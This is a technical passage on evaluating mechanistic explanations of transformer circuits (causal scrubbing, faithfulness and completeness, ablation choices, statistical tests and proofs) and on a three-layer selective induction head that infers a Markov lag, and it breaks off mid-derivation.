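Ablation and patching show which parts matter. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues developed at Redwood Research, also tests a claim about what each part represents. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of intermediate quantities and matches each quantity to a part of the network. The algorithm then works backwards from the output. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which the hypothesised quantity has the same value, and applies the same rule to everything that feeds into that part. For parts that should not matter, it uses their values on a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before, even though its internal values now come from many inputs.

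In D A B C A, for example, the key at position 3 should depend only on the token at position 2, so it can be taken from any sequence with A in second place, such as C A D D B. The query can be taken from any sequence that ends in A, and the copied value from any sequence with B in third place. A network that worked exactly as the induction account describes would still predict B after these substitutions.

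*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how Redwood's team ran this test on a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. The team used texts ending in tokens for which induction tends to be useful. Replacing the outputs of two induction heads with their outputs on other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the percentage of this increase that it undoes.

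| What the hypothesis lets the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account: current token for queries and values, previous token for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the token before those, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
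| Also the full behaviour of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The standard account therefore reduced the loss only to about 0.194. In every row, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores, which suggests that errors in queries, keys and values compound. The improvement from a third token again suggests matching on short runs of tokens. The last hypothesis scores best partly because it lets several heads run unchanged, so it explains less about them. A more specific version, which treated the heads that attend to copies as if they attended only to the current token, scored 86%.

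A score of 86% is hard to judge. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what such percentages meant. He thought the poor scores of accepted explanations were a real finding, and these scores contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails.

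A related line of work also makes swaps that *should* change the output. The experimenter then checks whether the network's output changes in the same way as the hypothesised algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory for this work.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it. Let $m$ be a measure of performance averaged over the data, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these definitions:

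$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, $M\setminus C$ is the network with the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

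Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full network and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 4.2, its faithfulness is $(4.2-1)/(5-1)=0.8$. If the network without the circuit reaches 1.4, the completeness score is $(1.4-1)/(5-1)=0.1$. The circuit then accounts for most of the behaviour, and the rest of the network produces little of it.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness when the network has redundant components. If a network has two identical induction heads, either of which is enough for the task, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness score is also 1, the worst value, because the other head can still perform the task when the circuit is removed.

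Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of completeness. They removed the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full network, and required the two to remain similar for every choice of $K$:

$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|\ \text{should be small}$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. Their circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the full network's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit also did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was at least as faithful, although it left out parts that the network uses.

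A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts. Removing parts one at a time doesn't test this adequately, because removing either of two identical heads changes nothing. For each part $v$, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a set $K$ such that removing $v$ has a large effect once $K$ is gone, as measured by $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$. If $v$ is one of two identical heads, $K$ is the other. Every head in their circuit passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

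### How the ablation method changes the score

Wang and colleagues got their 87% by mean-ablating whole heads at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues tried other methods on the same circuit. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the median score well above 100%. Scores were lower when they used resampled activations instead of means, or ablated at every token position instead of only the specified ones. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gave much higher values than dividing one average by another. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many single inputs.

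Faithfulness can therefore fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit whose logit difference was more than three times that of the full model. This can happen when a circuit omits parts of the model that reduce the logit difference. The score also depends on the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one small circuit scored 0.07 on the kind of sentence used to find it and −0.41 on a variant with filler.

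The ablation method can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of x's so far. One edge carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge appears necessary. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge appears irrelevant. Three automatic search methods that used resampling had seemed to fail on this network and another like it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit that resampling defines for each network. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

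The induction circuit has the same ambiguity. Its first-layer head attends to the previous token using only the position vectors, which are the same in every sequence. A circuit found by resampling could therefore omit the edge that determines where this head attends. That would be a mistake only if finding the previous token is part of the behaviour to explain.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

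Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements of a good score with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full network on about half of the inputs and do worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to that of the full network.
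- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They tested six published circuits. Two came from compiled programs and behaved as ideal circuits should. Of the four from trained networks, the induction circuit did best. It came from a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. It passed the independence and minimality tests but failed the equivalence test badly, outperforming the full model on only 3% of inputs. The rest of the network therefore contributes to these predictions, which fits Redwood's finding that the standard account is incomplete.

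Passing the independence test means only that the test did not detect a relationship in just 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test would miss a real relationship.

They also compared each circuit with random ones. The induction circuit was more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, so its score was not due to chance. Some larger circuits contained many unnecessary edges. Removing about half the edges of a GPT-2 circuit for comparing years did not make it less faithful.

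Li and colleagues took up these concerns in October 2026 and scored removal and recovery separately. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the model's answer preference when the symbol counts change, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ the change that remains after ablation, and $\Gamma$ the change that patching produces:

$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|},\qquad \text{recovery}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

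Both scores are needed because ablation can shrink an effect just by disrupting the network, while patching can produce an effect that other parts would have produced anyway. The recovery score also penalises overshooting. When the two symbols alternated, three heads scored 0.92 for removal and 0.91 for recovery. Random heads from the same layers scored about 0.06 and 0.05. When all the C's came first, even twelve heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76.

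The team then repeated the tests with eight kinds of replacement value. The lowest removal scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across the four orderings, so the heads still mattered but did not always meet the original thresholds. Heads chosen for one ordering sometimes failed completely on another.

### From tests to proofs

All these tests sample inputs, so a network could still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Testing every input would rule this out, but there are about $2\times10^{28}$ sequences of just 20 letters. Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), used explanations to avoid testing every input. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers turn an explanation into a program that examines the network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should give a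 bound close to the true accuracy with little computation.

The induction head shows how this could work. Suppose the first layer stores tokens exactly and the output copies them exactly. A program could check all 676 pairs of letters and find the smallest gap $g$ between the score of a match and that of a non-match. In a sequence of $n$ positions with one match, the matching position then gets at least

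$$\frac{e^g}{e^g+n-1}$$

of the attention. With $g=5$ and $n=20$ this is 0.89, more than half, so the network must answer correctly on every such sequence. With $n=200$ it is only 0.43 and the proof fails. The network might still be right, because the rest of the attention would usually be spread over many different letters.

Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer attention-only transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. More detailed explanations led to shorter proofs, and they judged each explanation by how tight a bound its proof gave. The main obstacle was what they called structureless errors, which are small, patternless deviations from the explained pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for all of these errors, and the effect of that assumption compounds from step to step. A three-layer circuit would have more steps over which it could compound. They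 suggested that arguments about typical cases might help, but such arguments would not guarantee the bound.

Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continued this work. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends using the method to check mechanistic explanations, no matter how researchers arrived at them.

### Explanations the data cannot separate

A circuit that passes these tests accounts for most of the behaviour on the inputs tested, under the chosen replacements. A different set of heads might also pass, and the description of what each head does could still be wrong. Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. For instance, if every A followed a D, the test could not show whether an induction head was matching a stored A or the D before it. An experimenter can generate synthetic sequences that separate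 the two, but natural text may contain no suitable examples.

An incomplete explanation can also score well on these tests. A network may have one part that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it does not apply. On inputs where the rule works, the second part can only lower the score, so a circuit without it can score as well as the full network or better.

Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input can catch such gaps. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found detects which name has appeared twice and picks the other, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, the error rate was 0.4%. The prediction was correct, but some heads also attended to the added name, which their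 account had not covered.

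## 2025: a task in which the relevant past token is unknown

D'Angelo and colleagues designed a task in which a network has to infer how far back to look. They generate each sequence in three steps:

1. Pick a lag $k$ at random from a fixed set $\mathcal K$, such as {1, 2, 3}, with equal probabilities.
2. Draw the first $\hat k$ tokens independently from the stationary distribution of the transition matrix $P$, where $\hat k$ is the largest lag in the set.
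3. Draw every later token from the row of $P$ that belongs to the token $k$ steps back.

From position $\hat k+1$ onwards, the probability of each token is therefore

$$\Pr(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}) = P_{s_{i-k},\,s_i}$$

The network receives only the tokens. The matrix and the set of possible lags are the same in every sequence, so the network can store both in its weights during training. The lag changes from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer it from the context. Nichani and colleagues had studied the reverse case, with a fixed dependency graph and a new matrix for every sequence.

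D'Angelo and colleagues chose this design because the relationship between two words in natural language can change with the words around them. The design imitates this only loosely, because the lag stays fixed within each sequence. In a later variant, D'Angelo and Flammarion draw a new lag at every token.

The second step makes every sequence start with the same number of independent tokens, so that number gives no clue to the lag. Each token considered alone also has the same distribution under every lag, so the expected share of each symbol doesn't depend on the lag either. Evidence about the lag has to come from how tokens relate to each other.

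### Why the chains are interleaved

A small example will serve from here on. The symbols are A and B, each token repeats the one it depends on with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, and the lag is 1 or 2. The network reads

A A A A B A B A

and has to predict the ninth token.

If the lag is 2, the odd and even positions form two separate, interleaved Markov chains. The odd positions are A A B B and the even positions are A A A A, so only one of the six transitions is a switch. If the lag is 1, the sequence is a single chain and its last four transitions are all switches. In general, a sequence with lag $k$ is $k$ interleaved chains that share one transition matrix.

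The idea is older than transformers. Batu, Guha and Kannan (2004), in *Inferring Mixtures of Markov Chains*, studied how to recover several chains from a single stream of their outputs. Applications include gene finding and intrusion detection. Seroussi, Szpankowski and Weinberger (2011), in *Deinterleaving Finite Memory Processes via Penalized Maximum Likelihood*, defined the general case, in which a random switch picks one chain at each step to produce the next symbol while the others stay idle. Their chains have separate alphabets, and the observer has to work out which symbols belong to the same chain.

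In the task of D'Angelo and colleagues, the chains share an alphabet but take turns in a fixed order, and the only unknown is how many there are. Because the order is fixed, each chain produces a token every $k$ steps. The sequence is therefore a Markov chain of order $k$, meaning that the last $k$ tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. Of those $k$ tokens, only the oldest has any effect. With random switching, a chain may stay idle for any length of time, so no fixed number of recent tokens is generally enough to predict the next one.

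### The best possible prediction

For each candidate lag, the likelihood is the probability of the observed sequence if that lag were the true one:

$$L_k = \prod_{i=\hat k+1}^{T} P_{s_{i-k},\,s_i}$$

The product leaves out the first $\hat k$ tokens, which have the same probability under every lag. All lags are equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives each one the weight

$$w_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal K} L_j}$$

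Bayesian model averaging predicts the next token by averaging the predictions of all the lags with these weights:

$$\hat p(s) = \sum_{k\in\mathcal K} w_k\, P_{s_{T+1-k},\,s}$$

No predictor that sees only the tokens can do better on average. Given the context, the next token is $s$ with probability $\hat p(s)$, because the lag is uncertain. A predictor that assigns the probabilities $f(s)$ instead has an expected loss of

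$$-\sum_s \hat p(s)\log f(s) = -\sum_s \hat p(s)\log \hat p(s) + \sum_s \hat p(s)\log\frac{\hat p(s)}{f(s)}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $f$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat p$ to $f$, so the loss is lowest when $f=\hat p$. D'Angelo and colleagues score predictions by their divergence from the true distribution. This shifts the loss by an amount that does not depend on $f$, so the same predictor is best.

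In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) give this argument for any collection of random sources. It also applies to training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a network trained to predict sequences from many sources should come close to the Bayesian average, provided that the network can represent it and that training converges. Successful training would therefore produce a close match to the Bayesian average however the network computes its predictions. Ortega and colleagues stress that a trained system can behave as if it updated probabilities by Bayes' rule without computing those updates explicitly.

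### From averaging to choosing

The table follows the example from position 3, the first position where both lags yield a prediction. The last column gives the probability that Bayesian averaging assigned to each token, given the tokens before it.

| Position | Token | Probability under lag 1 | Probability under lag 2 | Odds for lag 2 after this token | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
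| 3 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 7 | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81 | 0.82 |
| 8 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 729 | 0.89 |

Multiplying down the columns gives $L_1 = 0.9^2\times0.1^4 = 0.000081$ and $L_2 = 0.9^5\times0.1 = 0.059049$, so the odds are 729 to 1 for lag 2. If the lag is 2, the ninth token depends on the B at position 7 and is B with probability 0.9. If the lag is 1, it depends on the A at position 8 and is B with probability 0.1. The average is

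$$\frac{729\times0.9 + 1\times0.1}{730} \approx 0.899$$

The maximum likelihood prediction uses only the lag with the largest $L_k$, which is lag 2 here, and would give 0.9.

The two predictions approach each other because evidence for the true lag accumulates. When the true lag points to a token $a$ and a wrong lag points to a token $b$, the next token comes from row $a$ of the matrix. On average, it increases the log odds of the true lag over the wrong one by the divergence between rows $a$ and $b$, which is never negative. In the example, the divergence is zero if the two tokens are equal, as at positions 3 to 5, and $0.8\ln 9$, about 1.76, if they differ.

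How fast the odds grow depends on the true lag. In a long sequence with lag 2, neighbouring tokens belong to different chains and differ half the time, so the average gain is 0.88 per token. With lag 1, neighbours differ only a tenth of the time and the average gain is 0.18. At these rates, reaching odds of 729 to 1 takes about 7 or 8 tokens when the true lag is 2, but about 37 or 38 when it is 1.

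Shalizi (2009) proved in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that, even when observations depend on each other, a wrong hypothesis loses weight exponentially under certain conditions on the data and the starting weights. The rate depends on how much worse it predicts per observation than the best hypothesis available. For the lags, this means that the weight of the true lag approaches 1, so averaging over the lags becomes nearly the same as using the true lag alone.

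The weights may never settle if two hypotheses predict equally well, but Ortega and colleagues note that the predictions of a Bayesian average still converge to the truth. If all rows of $P$ were the same, for instance, every lag would give the same prediction, so the weights would stay equal and the choice of lag would not matter.

Not knowing the lag also adds only a limited amount to the total loss. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions (2023)*, the cumulative loss of a Bayesian average exceeds that of the best single hypothesis by at most the logarithm of 1 over that hypothesis's starting weight. With $K$ equally likely lags, this limit is $\log K$, however long the sequence is. In the example, the limit is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, and by position 8 the cumulative loss is already 0.692 above that of the lag-2 hypothesis.

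Choosing a single lag is riskier than averaging early in the sequence. Before position 6 the lags are tied, and a predictor that picked lag 1 would give the actual token a probability of 0.1, while averaging would give it 0.5. By position 9 the two strategies differ by only about 0.001, so short contexts are better for testing whether a network averages or chooses.

### Counting whole contexts

The task can also be solved without working out the lag. A chain that depends on the token $k$ steps back is also a chain of order $\hat k$, where $\hat k$ is the largest lag. A network could therefore look for earlier places where the last $\hat k$ tokens occurred in the same order, and count which tokens came next. *What One Cannot, Two Can (2025)* calls this the conditional $k$-gram model and proves that a two-layer transformer can represent it.

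In the example, the last two tokens are B A. This pair occurred only once before, at positions 5 and 6, and B followed, so counting also predicts B. Adding 1 to each count, as Edelman and colleagues did in their estimate, gives B a probability of 2/3. An ordinary induction head would do worse, giving B a probability of only 0.4, because it matches just the current A, and earlier As were followed by A three times and by B twice.

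With longer lags, such matches become rare. An alphabet of $q$ symbols has $q^{\hat k}$ contexts of length $\hat k$, each with its own $q-1$ free probabilities. D'Angelo and colleagues use five symbols and 128-token sequences. With lags up to 3, there are 125 contexts, and a sequence contains 125 tokens with at least three predecessors, so each context is observed once on average. With lags up to 5, there are 3,125 contexts and only 123 observations.

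D'Angelo and colleagues put the number of samples that counting needs at the order of $q^{\hat k+1}$. A statistical result by Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, supports this growth rate. They studied the best achievable error, in the worst case, for predicting the next symbol of an unknown chain of order $m$ from $n$ observations. For a fixed $m$ of at least 2 and enough data, this error is proportional to

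$$\frac{q^{m+1}}{n}\,\log\frac{n}{q^{m+1}}$$

Each increase of one in the order therefore multiplies the data needed by $q$. The result covers every chain of order $m$, including those in which all $m$ tokens matter, so it describes a predictor that does not use the special structure of this task. A predictor that has already stored $P$ does not need most of this data, because it uses the context only to identify which of a few lags is right.

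An advantage of counting is that it does not depend on a stored matrix. Testing the network on sequences from a matrix that never occurred in training could therefore distinguish the two strategies. A network that counts should still predict well if the context is long enough, whereas a network that relies on its stored $P$ would evaluate the lags with the wrong probabilities.

### What a mechanism has to compute

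Taking logarithms turns the product in the likelihood into a sum:

$$\log L_k = \sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T} \log P_{s_{i-k},\,s_i}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(\log L_k)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal K}\exp(\log L_j)}$$

A mechanism that uses the stored matrix to infer the lag therefore has to compare each token with the tokens at every candidate lag, add up the comparisons separately for each lag, and use the totals to choose which past token should determine the prediction. In the example, the totals are −9.42 for lag 1 and −2.83 for lag 2, so the mechanism chooses the B at position 7. The formula for $w_k$ is the softmax function, which every attention head already applies.

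A network can choose correctly in the long run with any score whose average is highest for the true lag, so it need not compute exact log-probabilities for the comparisons. The example can't show which score a network uses, because its matrix distinguishes only between equal and unequal tokens. Lag 2 has five matches in six comparisons and lag 1 has two, so any score that is higher for matches would rank lag 2 above lag 1.

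Each of the three attention layers could perform one operation, but having as many layers as operations does not rule out a network that performs two operations in one layer.

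## The three-layer solution, layer by layer

D'Angelo and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer disentangled transformer by hand so that it makes the comparisons, pools them and selects a token to copy. The construction works for any $K$ consecutive lags, such as {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}, and uses one head in the first layer, $K$ heads in the second and one in the third. It proves that such a network can solve the task, but doesn't show that training produces one.

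The whole network depends on the normalised transition probability. For token $i$ and lag $k$ it is

$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P_{s_{i-k},\,s_i}}{D_i}, \qquad D_i = \sum_{m\in\mathcal K} P_{s_{i-m},\,s_i}$$

This is the probability of the token given the one $k$ steps back, as a share of the total $D_i$ over all candidate lags. It equals the probability that Bayes' rule would give lag $k$ on the evidence of token $i$ alone. The network averages these shares over the sequence and feeds the averages into a softmax:

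$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T-\hat k}\sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar p_k)}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal K}\exp(\beta\,\bar p_m)}$$

Its prediction for the next token is $\sum_k \tilde w_k\,P_{s_{T+1-k},\,s}$. The constant $\beta$ scales the averages and so sets the sharpness of the choice.

### Layer 1: comparing each token with its candidates

The first attention matrix has one block that compares tokens and one that compares positions:

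$$\tilde A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} (\log P)^\top & 0\\ 0 & A^{(1)}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(1)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} +M & \text{if } i-j\in\mathcal K\\ -M & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is a large constant, and the logarithm applies to each entry of $P$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $\log P_{s_j,s_i}$ plus or minus $M$.

The softmax exponentiates each score, which turns $\log P$ back into $P$ and multiplies it by $e^{M}$ or $e^{-M}$. The factor $e^{M}$ is the same for all candidate positions and cancels. All other positions have a relative factor of $e^{-2M}$, which is about two billionths at $M=10$. The attention weight on candidate position $i-k$ is therefore its transition probability divided by the sum of the candidates' transition probabilities, which is $\tilde p_{i,k}$.

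In the running example, A A A A B A B A, a token repeats the one it depends on with probability 0.9, and the lag is 1 or 2. The token at position 8 is A. The token one step back is B, which would produce an A with probability 0.1, and the token two steps back is A, which would produce one with probability 0.9. These probabilities happen to sum to 1, so they are also the attention weights. At position 3, both candidates are A and would produce an A with probability 0.9, so each gets a weight of 0.5.

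A head outputs only a weighted average, so later layers normally cannot recover its attention weights. Here they can, because the head copies each candidate's one-hot position code along with its token. Each code has its single 1 in a different slot, so the average holds each weight in its own slot. At position $i$, the weight for lag $k$ is in slot $i-k$. For example, at position 8, slot 7 holds 0.1 and slot 6 holds 0.9.

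| Position | Token | Value for lag 1 | Its slot | Value for lag 2 | Its slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | A | 0.1 | 5 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 7 | B | 0.1 | 6 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 8 | A | 0.1 | 7 | 0.9 | 6 |

The table leaves out positions 1 and 2, which carry no evidence about the lag and which the second layer ignores. The head also copies a blend of the candidate tokens (0.9 A and 0.1 B at position 8), but the construction never uses it.

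### Layer 2: pooling without mixing

The evidence for each lag is now spread over the sequence and must all be collected at the last position. A single head that attended evenly to positions 3 to 8 would mix values from different lags, because a slot number records an absolute position rather than a lag. For example, position 8 keeps its lag-2 value in slot 6, and position 7 keeps its lag-1 value there too. An even average would combine the 0.9 and the 0.1, and slot 6 alone would no longer show how much came from each lag.

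With $K$ consecutive lags, every position fills $K$ neighbouring slots, so two positions at least $K$ apart never share one. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore let each head attend only to every $K$-th position, and use $K$ heads with shifted patterns so that together they cover everything. The attention matrix of head $h$ has a single non-zero block, which compares positions with positions:

$$A^{(2,h)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} +M & \text{if } i\ge j>\hat k \text{ and } (i-j)\bmod K = h-1\\ -M & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

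All permitted positions have the same score, so they get equal attention whatever tokens they hold. With ten tokens and lags 1, 2 and 3, one head at position 10 attends to positions 4, 7 and 10, another to positions 6 and 9, and the third to positions 5 and 8.

The running example needs two heads. At position 8, head 1 attends to positions 8, 6 and 4, and head 2 to positions 7, 5 and 3. Each head divides the values from the table by three and leaves them in their slots:

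| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| Lag it belongs to | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Lag it belongs to | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |

The lags alternate from slot to slot, in opposite order for the two heads. Adding up the slots of each lag gives every head's separate average:

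| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 (positions 4, 6, 8) | 0.233 | 0.767 |
| Head 2 (positions 3, 5, 7) | 0.367 | 0.633 |
| Mean of the two heads | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last row contains the averages $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ that the formula requires, but the second layer has not computed them. It has only brought the scaled values to position 8, in separate slots. The third layer sums the values within each lag as part of an attention score.

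### Layer 3: choosing a token to copy

The network predicts token $i+1$ from position $i$. If the lag is $k$, that token depends on the token at position $i-k+1$, so when $i=8$ the candidates are position 8 for lag 1 and position 7 for lag 2. A position block like the one in the first layer, shifted by one step, gives $+M$ to the candidates and $-M$ to all other positions. The pooled evidence then determines the choice among the candidates.

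Write $x^{(h)}_{i,c}$ for the number that second-layer head $h$ has left in slot $c$ at position $i$. The third-layer score is then

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \pm M + \sum_{h=1}^{K}\sum_{c} B^{(h)}_{c,j}\,x^{(h)}_{i,c}, \qquad B^{(h)}_{c,j} = \begin{cases}\beta/K & \text{if } c-j+h \text{ is a multiple of } K\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the candidate at position 8, the rule selects the odd slots of head 1 and the even slots of head 2. These are the slots with lag-1 values. For the candidate at position 7 it selects the other slots, which hold the lag-2 values. With $\beta=10$ and two heads, $\beta/K$ is 5, and the scores, apart from the shared $M$, are

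$$5\,(0.233+0.367) = 3 \quad\text{for position 8}, \qquad 5\,(0.767+0.633) = 7 \quad\text{for position 7.}$$

The softmax turns a lead of 4 into weights of 0.018 and 0.982, so the head copies almost pure B from position 7.

The pattern in $B$ repeats every $K$ positions, so positions 6, 4 and 2 receive the same 3 as position 8. The constant $M$ has to be large enough to rule them out. In their experiments, D'Angelo and colleagues set $M$ to 500 and $\beta$ to 100.

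This step is Q-composition because a total gathered at the current position determines where the head attends. The version above comes from the paper's appendix. The version in the main text produces the same scores by also using information in the key. In that version, the second layer also copies position codes, so every position contains a record of where its second-layer heads attended. A shifted copy of that record marks the slots to add.

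The formula for $\tilde w_k$ weights every comparison equally, which is exact only if all second-layer heads attend to the same number of positions. In the ten-token example, one head averages over three positions and the others over two, so each value in a group of two counts slightly more than each value in the group of three. The difference shrinks as the sequence grows.

Finally, the output matrix applies $P^\top$ to the copied token and ignores the rest of the stream. B gets a probability of

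$$0.982\times 0.9 + 0.018\times 0.1 \approx 0.886.$$

Here the network outputs probabilities directly. If a softmax follows the output layer, as in ordinary language models, the output matrix holds $\log P^\top$ instead. The two versions agree when the head copies a single token but differ slightly when it copies a mixture. In the example, the softmax version would give B a probability of about 0.893.

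### The selective induction head

As $\beta$ grows, the third layer puts all its attention on the position that belongs to the lag with the highest average, and copies the token there. D'Angelo and colleagues call this kind of circuit a selective induction head. Their definition requires only that earlier layers compute a score for each candidate rule from the context, and that the last layer attend to the token that the best-scoring rule points to, so a network that used a different score or pooled it differently would still qualify.

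An ordinary induction head applies the same rule to every sequence. In the example, it would attend to positions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the positions right after an A. The selective head attends to position 7 because lag 2 has explained the sequence better, and it would do the same with different tokens at positions 7 and 8 if the pooled evidence were the same.

The word "copying" also means something slightly different here. A selective induction head fetches the token on which the next one depends, and the output matrix looks up what tends to follow, rather than the head raising the logit of the token it attends to. In the example, both methods predict B because tokens usually repeat. If the matrix made switching more likely than repeating, the head would copy a B to predict an A, and would fail the behavioural test that Olsson and colleagues used to find induction heads.

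### Adding probabilities instead of logarithms

The circuit's answer of 0.886 is close to the exact Bayesian answer of 0.899 in the example, but the circuit computes it differently. It adds the normalised probabilities $\tilde p_{i,k}$ and divides by the number of tokens. If it added their logarithms instead and did not divide, a softmax with $\beta=1$ would return exactly the Bayesian weights. Normalising does not cause the difference, because the denominator of $\tilde p_{i,k}$ is the same for every lag.

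This follows from the architecture, because the log-probabilities exist only as scores inside the first layer's softmax, which exponentiates them before the head writes to the residual stream. Without an MLP, no later part of this construction takes the logarithm again.

With two lags, the difference between the methods has a simple form. Suppose one lag gives a token probability $a$ and the other gives it probability $b$. Bayes' rule adds $\ln(a/b)$ to the log odds, while the circuit adds

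$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac ab\right)$$

to the difference between its two sums. This quantity always lies between −1 and 1. For weak evidence it is about half the Bayesian amount, and for strong evidence it levels off.

Under Bayes' rule, each of the last three tokens in the example adds $\ln 9$, about 2.2, to the log odds, which brings the odds to 729 to 1. In the circuit, each adds 0.8, for a total of 2.4. Dividing by the six comparisons and multiplying by $\beta=10$ gives log odds of 4, or odds of about 55 to 1. All informative tokens here are equally informative, so the circuit ranks the lags exactly as Bayes' rule does and differs only in its confidence.

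With other matrices, the circuit and Bayes' rule can also rank the lags differently. Suppose one token is 1,000 times as likely under lag 1, and three others are each three times as likely under lag 2. Bayes' rule favours lag 1 by 1,000 to 27. The circuit credits lag 1 with just under 1 and lag 2 with 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it picks lag 2. A single impossible transition permanently rules out a lag under Bayes' rule, but in the circuit it counts against that lag only by a limited amount, which other tokens can outweigh.

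### Whether the true lag wins

Since the circuit can disagree with the likelihood on a given sequence, one has to ask whether it gets the lag right in the long run. Over a long sequence, each average $\bar p_k$ approaches its expected value. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore state the following claim, in which $k$ is the true lag and $r$ is any other candidate:

$$\mathbb E\left[\tilde p_{i,r}\right] \le \mathbb E\left[\tilde p_{i,k}\right]$$

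They proved it for two lags. Let $p(s)$ be the row of $P$ for the token at the true lag, and $q(s)$ the row for the token at the other lag. The next token comes from $p$, so the expected normalised probabilities are

$$\text{true lag: } \sum_s p(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{p(s)+q(s)}, \qquad \text{other lag: } \sum_s p(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p(s)+q(s)}.$$

Both rows sum to 1, which means that

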